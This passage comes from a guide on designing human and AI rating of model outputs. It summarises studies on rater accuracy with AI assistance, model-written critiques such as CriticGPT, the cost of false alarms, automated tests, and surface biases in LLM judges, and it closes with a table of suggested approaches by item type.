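| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
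| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (inferred from the other columns) |

Quotations helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they accepted its mistakes despite an on-screen warning that the information could be misleading. Neither search results without selected quotations nor two opposing AI arguments made a significant difference, and the arguments gave raters much more to read.

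Every form of assistance made raters slower, and search results on their own slowed them most. A team that gives raters sources but shortens their time limit may therefore lose the benefit of the sources.

The benefit also faded with practice. In the last wave, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of these sentences, and quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A team should therefore retest its tools as its raters gain experience.

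Paying raters for accuracy helped less than giving them quotations. Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right. Unassisted raters slowed down, but their accuracy on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. Their accuracy did improve on sentences where the AI was wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much when offered the bonus.

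### Model-written critiques

An AI system can also point out possible errors, so that the rater confirms a problem instead of having to find it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a known flaw. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with eight AI-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. The raters had no time limit, and the critiques barely changed how long the task took.

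About the same share of critiques were valid with assistance (71%) as without it (73%). But raters wrote more critiques with assistance, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Raters edited only 15% of the AI critiques they used, which may mean the wording was good or that they accepted it too easily.

McAleese and colleagues studied code review using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find faults. Contractors could run the code and took a median of 50 minutes per review, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT had missed.

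CriticGPT also reported problems in ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. In 24% of those cases, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed that the problems substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Part of the difference arises because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of these reviewers may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented.

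More recent work shows that people still miss many errors when they check an AI's judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so missed errors don't always mean people adopted the AI's view. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers with explanations, which raised accuracy on low-confidence items from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

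The annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) corrected labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI less favourably wrongly changed more correct labels but were more accurate overall, because they left fewer errors in place. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people handled the next seven, so showing raters a few AI mistakes at the start may not make them more careful. Having raters record a choice before they see any AI advice is a more promising safeguard. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance, though a second decision takes extra time.

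*Counsel* (2026) saved effort by asking people to review only the passages that AI judges had flagged. This shows how many of the flags were right but can't reveal the errors that the judges missed. A team that uses critiques should therefore have someone check a sample of unflagged passages too.

False alarms use up the time that critiques are meant to save. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for whether a comment is worth showing:

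value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 6 minutes, any comment takes 1.5 minutes to verify, and a false alarm wastes another 2 minutes. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 44% chance of being right. If verifying takes 4 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A few reliable comments therefore help a rater with little time more than a long list does.

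OpenAI tuned its code reviewer in this way, accepting that it would miss somewhat more bugs. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This shows that the comments were often useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

Developers have replaced human comparison most where a program can run the answer. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks favor catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms, because no person has to read each warning.

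Tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, faulty programs passed simple tests. According to *Aletheia* (2026), runnable code with test cases is scarce even in collections of competition problems, and writing large numbers of tests by hand is impractical. Automatically generated tests often leave gaps.

AI judges can grade work that no program can test. Singh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to grade their professional tasks with a rubric that specified what to look for, and it agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts. The automatic grader in *GDPval* had no such detailed criteria and agreed with experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' 71% agreement with each other.

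The main attraction of using language models to compare answers is their low cost. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand comparisons for five language models from 2026. At 15 minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, a thousand comparisons by people would cost $3,750.

The surface biases of these judges have changed but not disappeared. Lukassen and colleagues altered one feature of a pair of answers at a time and counted how many verdicts changed, subtracting the changes that occurred when they resubmitted the same pair unaltered. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All five newer models penalised padding, even when the padded answer was better. An emotional tone or an invented citation still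 swayed them.

In one set of questions, both answers were correct but one was clearer. The newer models chose the clearer answer 94–98% of the time, but only 77–84% of the time after the researchers padded an answer or gave it an emotional tone. These figures don't measure how well the models catch factual errors, and the researchers didn't test a confident tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covered 12 biases, including length and assertiveness, and found that even strong judges, such as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of the 12.

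Adding more AI judges may not fix this, for the same reason that adding rushed raters doesn't. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text and cost about a 37th as much as the language models. Both kinds of model tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Part of the overlap may come from rewrites that changed more than the intended feature, but agreement between AI judges is still weak evidence that a verdict is right. A team should audit an AI judge on conflicting pairs, just as it would a human rater.

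### Choosing by type of item

The time allowances in the table are initial estimates to be corrected using an untimed pilot. They are based on half a minute per claim for short answers with a source supplied and 1.5 minutes per claim for long ones.

| Item | Approach to try first | Starting allowance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual: two 50-word answers | Supply quoted evidence and have one rater check every claim | About 5 minutes | The quotations leave out contrary evidence |
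| Long factual: two 500-word answers | One person checks the 10 or so claims that matter most; others then judge preference | About 21 minutes for the checker and 6 for each other rater | Errors in the unchecked claims |
| Code | Run tests, then have a programmer review the AI's comments and the parts that the tests don't cover | Set by the pilot; contractors took about 50 minutes to write a review | Wrong programs that pass weak tests |
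| Open-ended writing: two 500-word pieces | Several raters read both pieces in full; someone else checks any factual claims | At least 6 minutes for each rater | A shared liking for length or polish |
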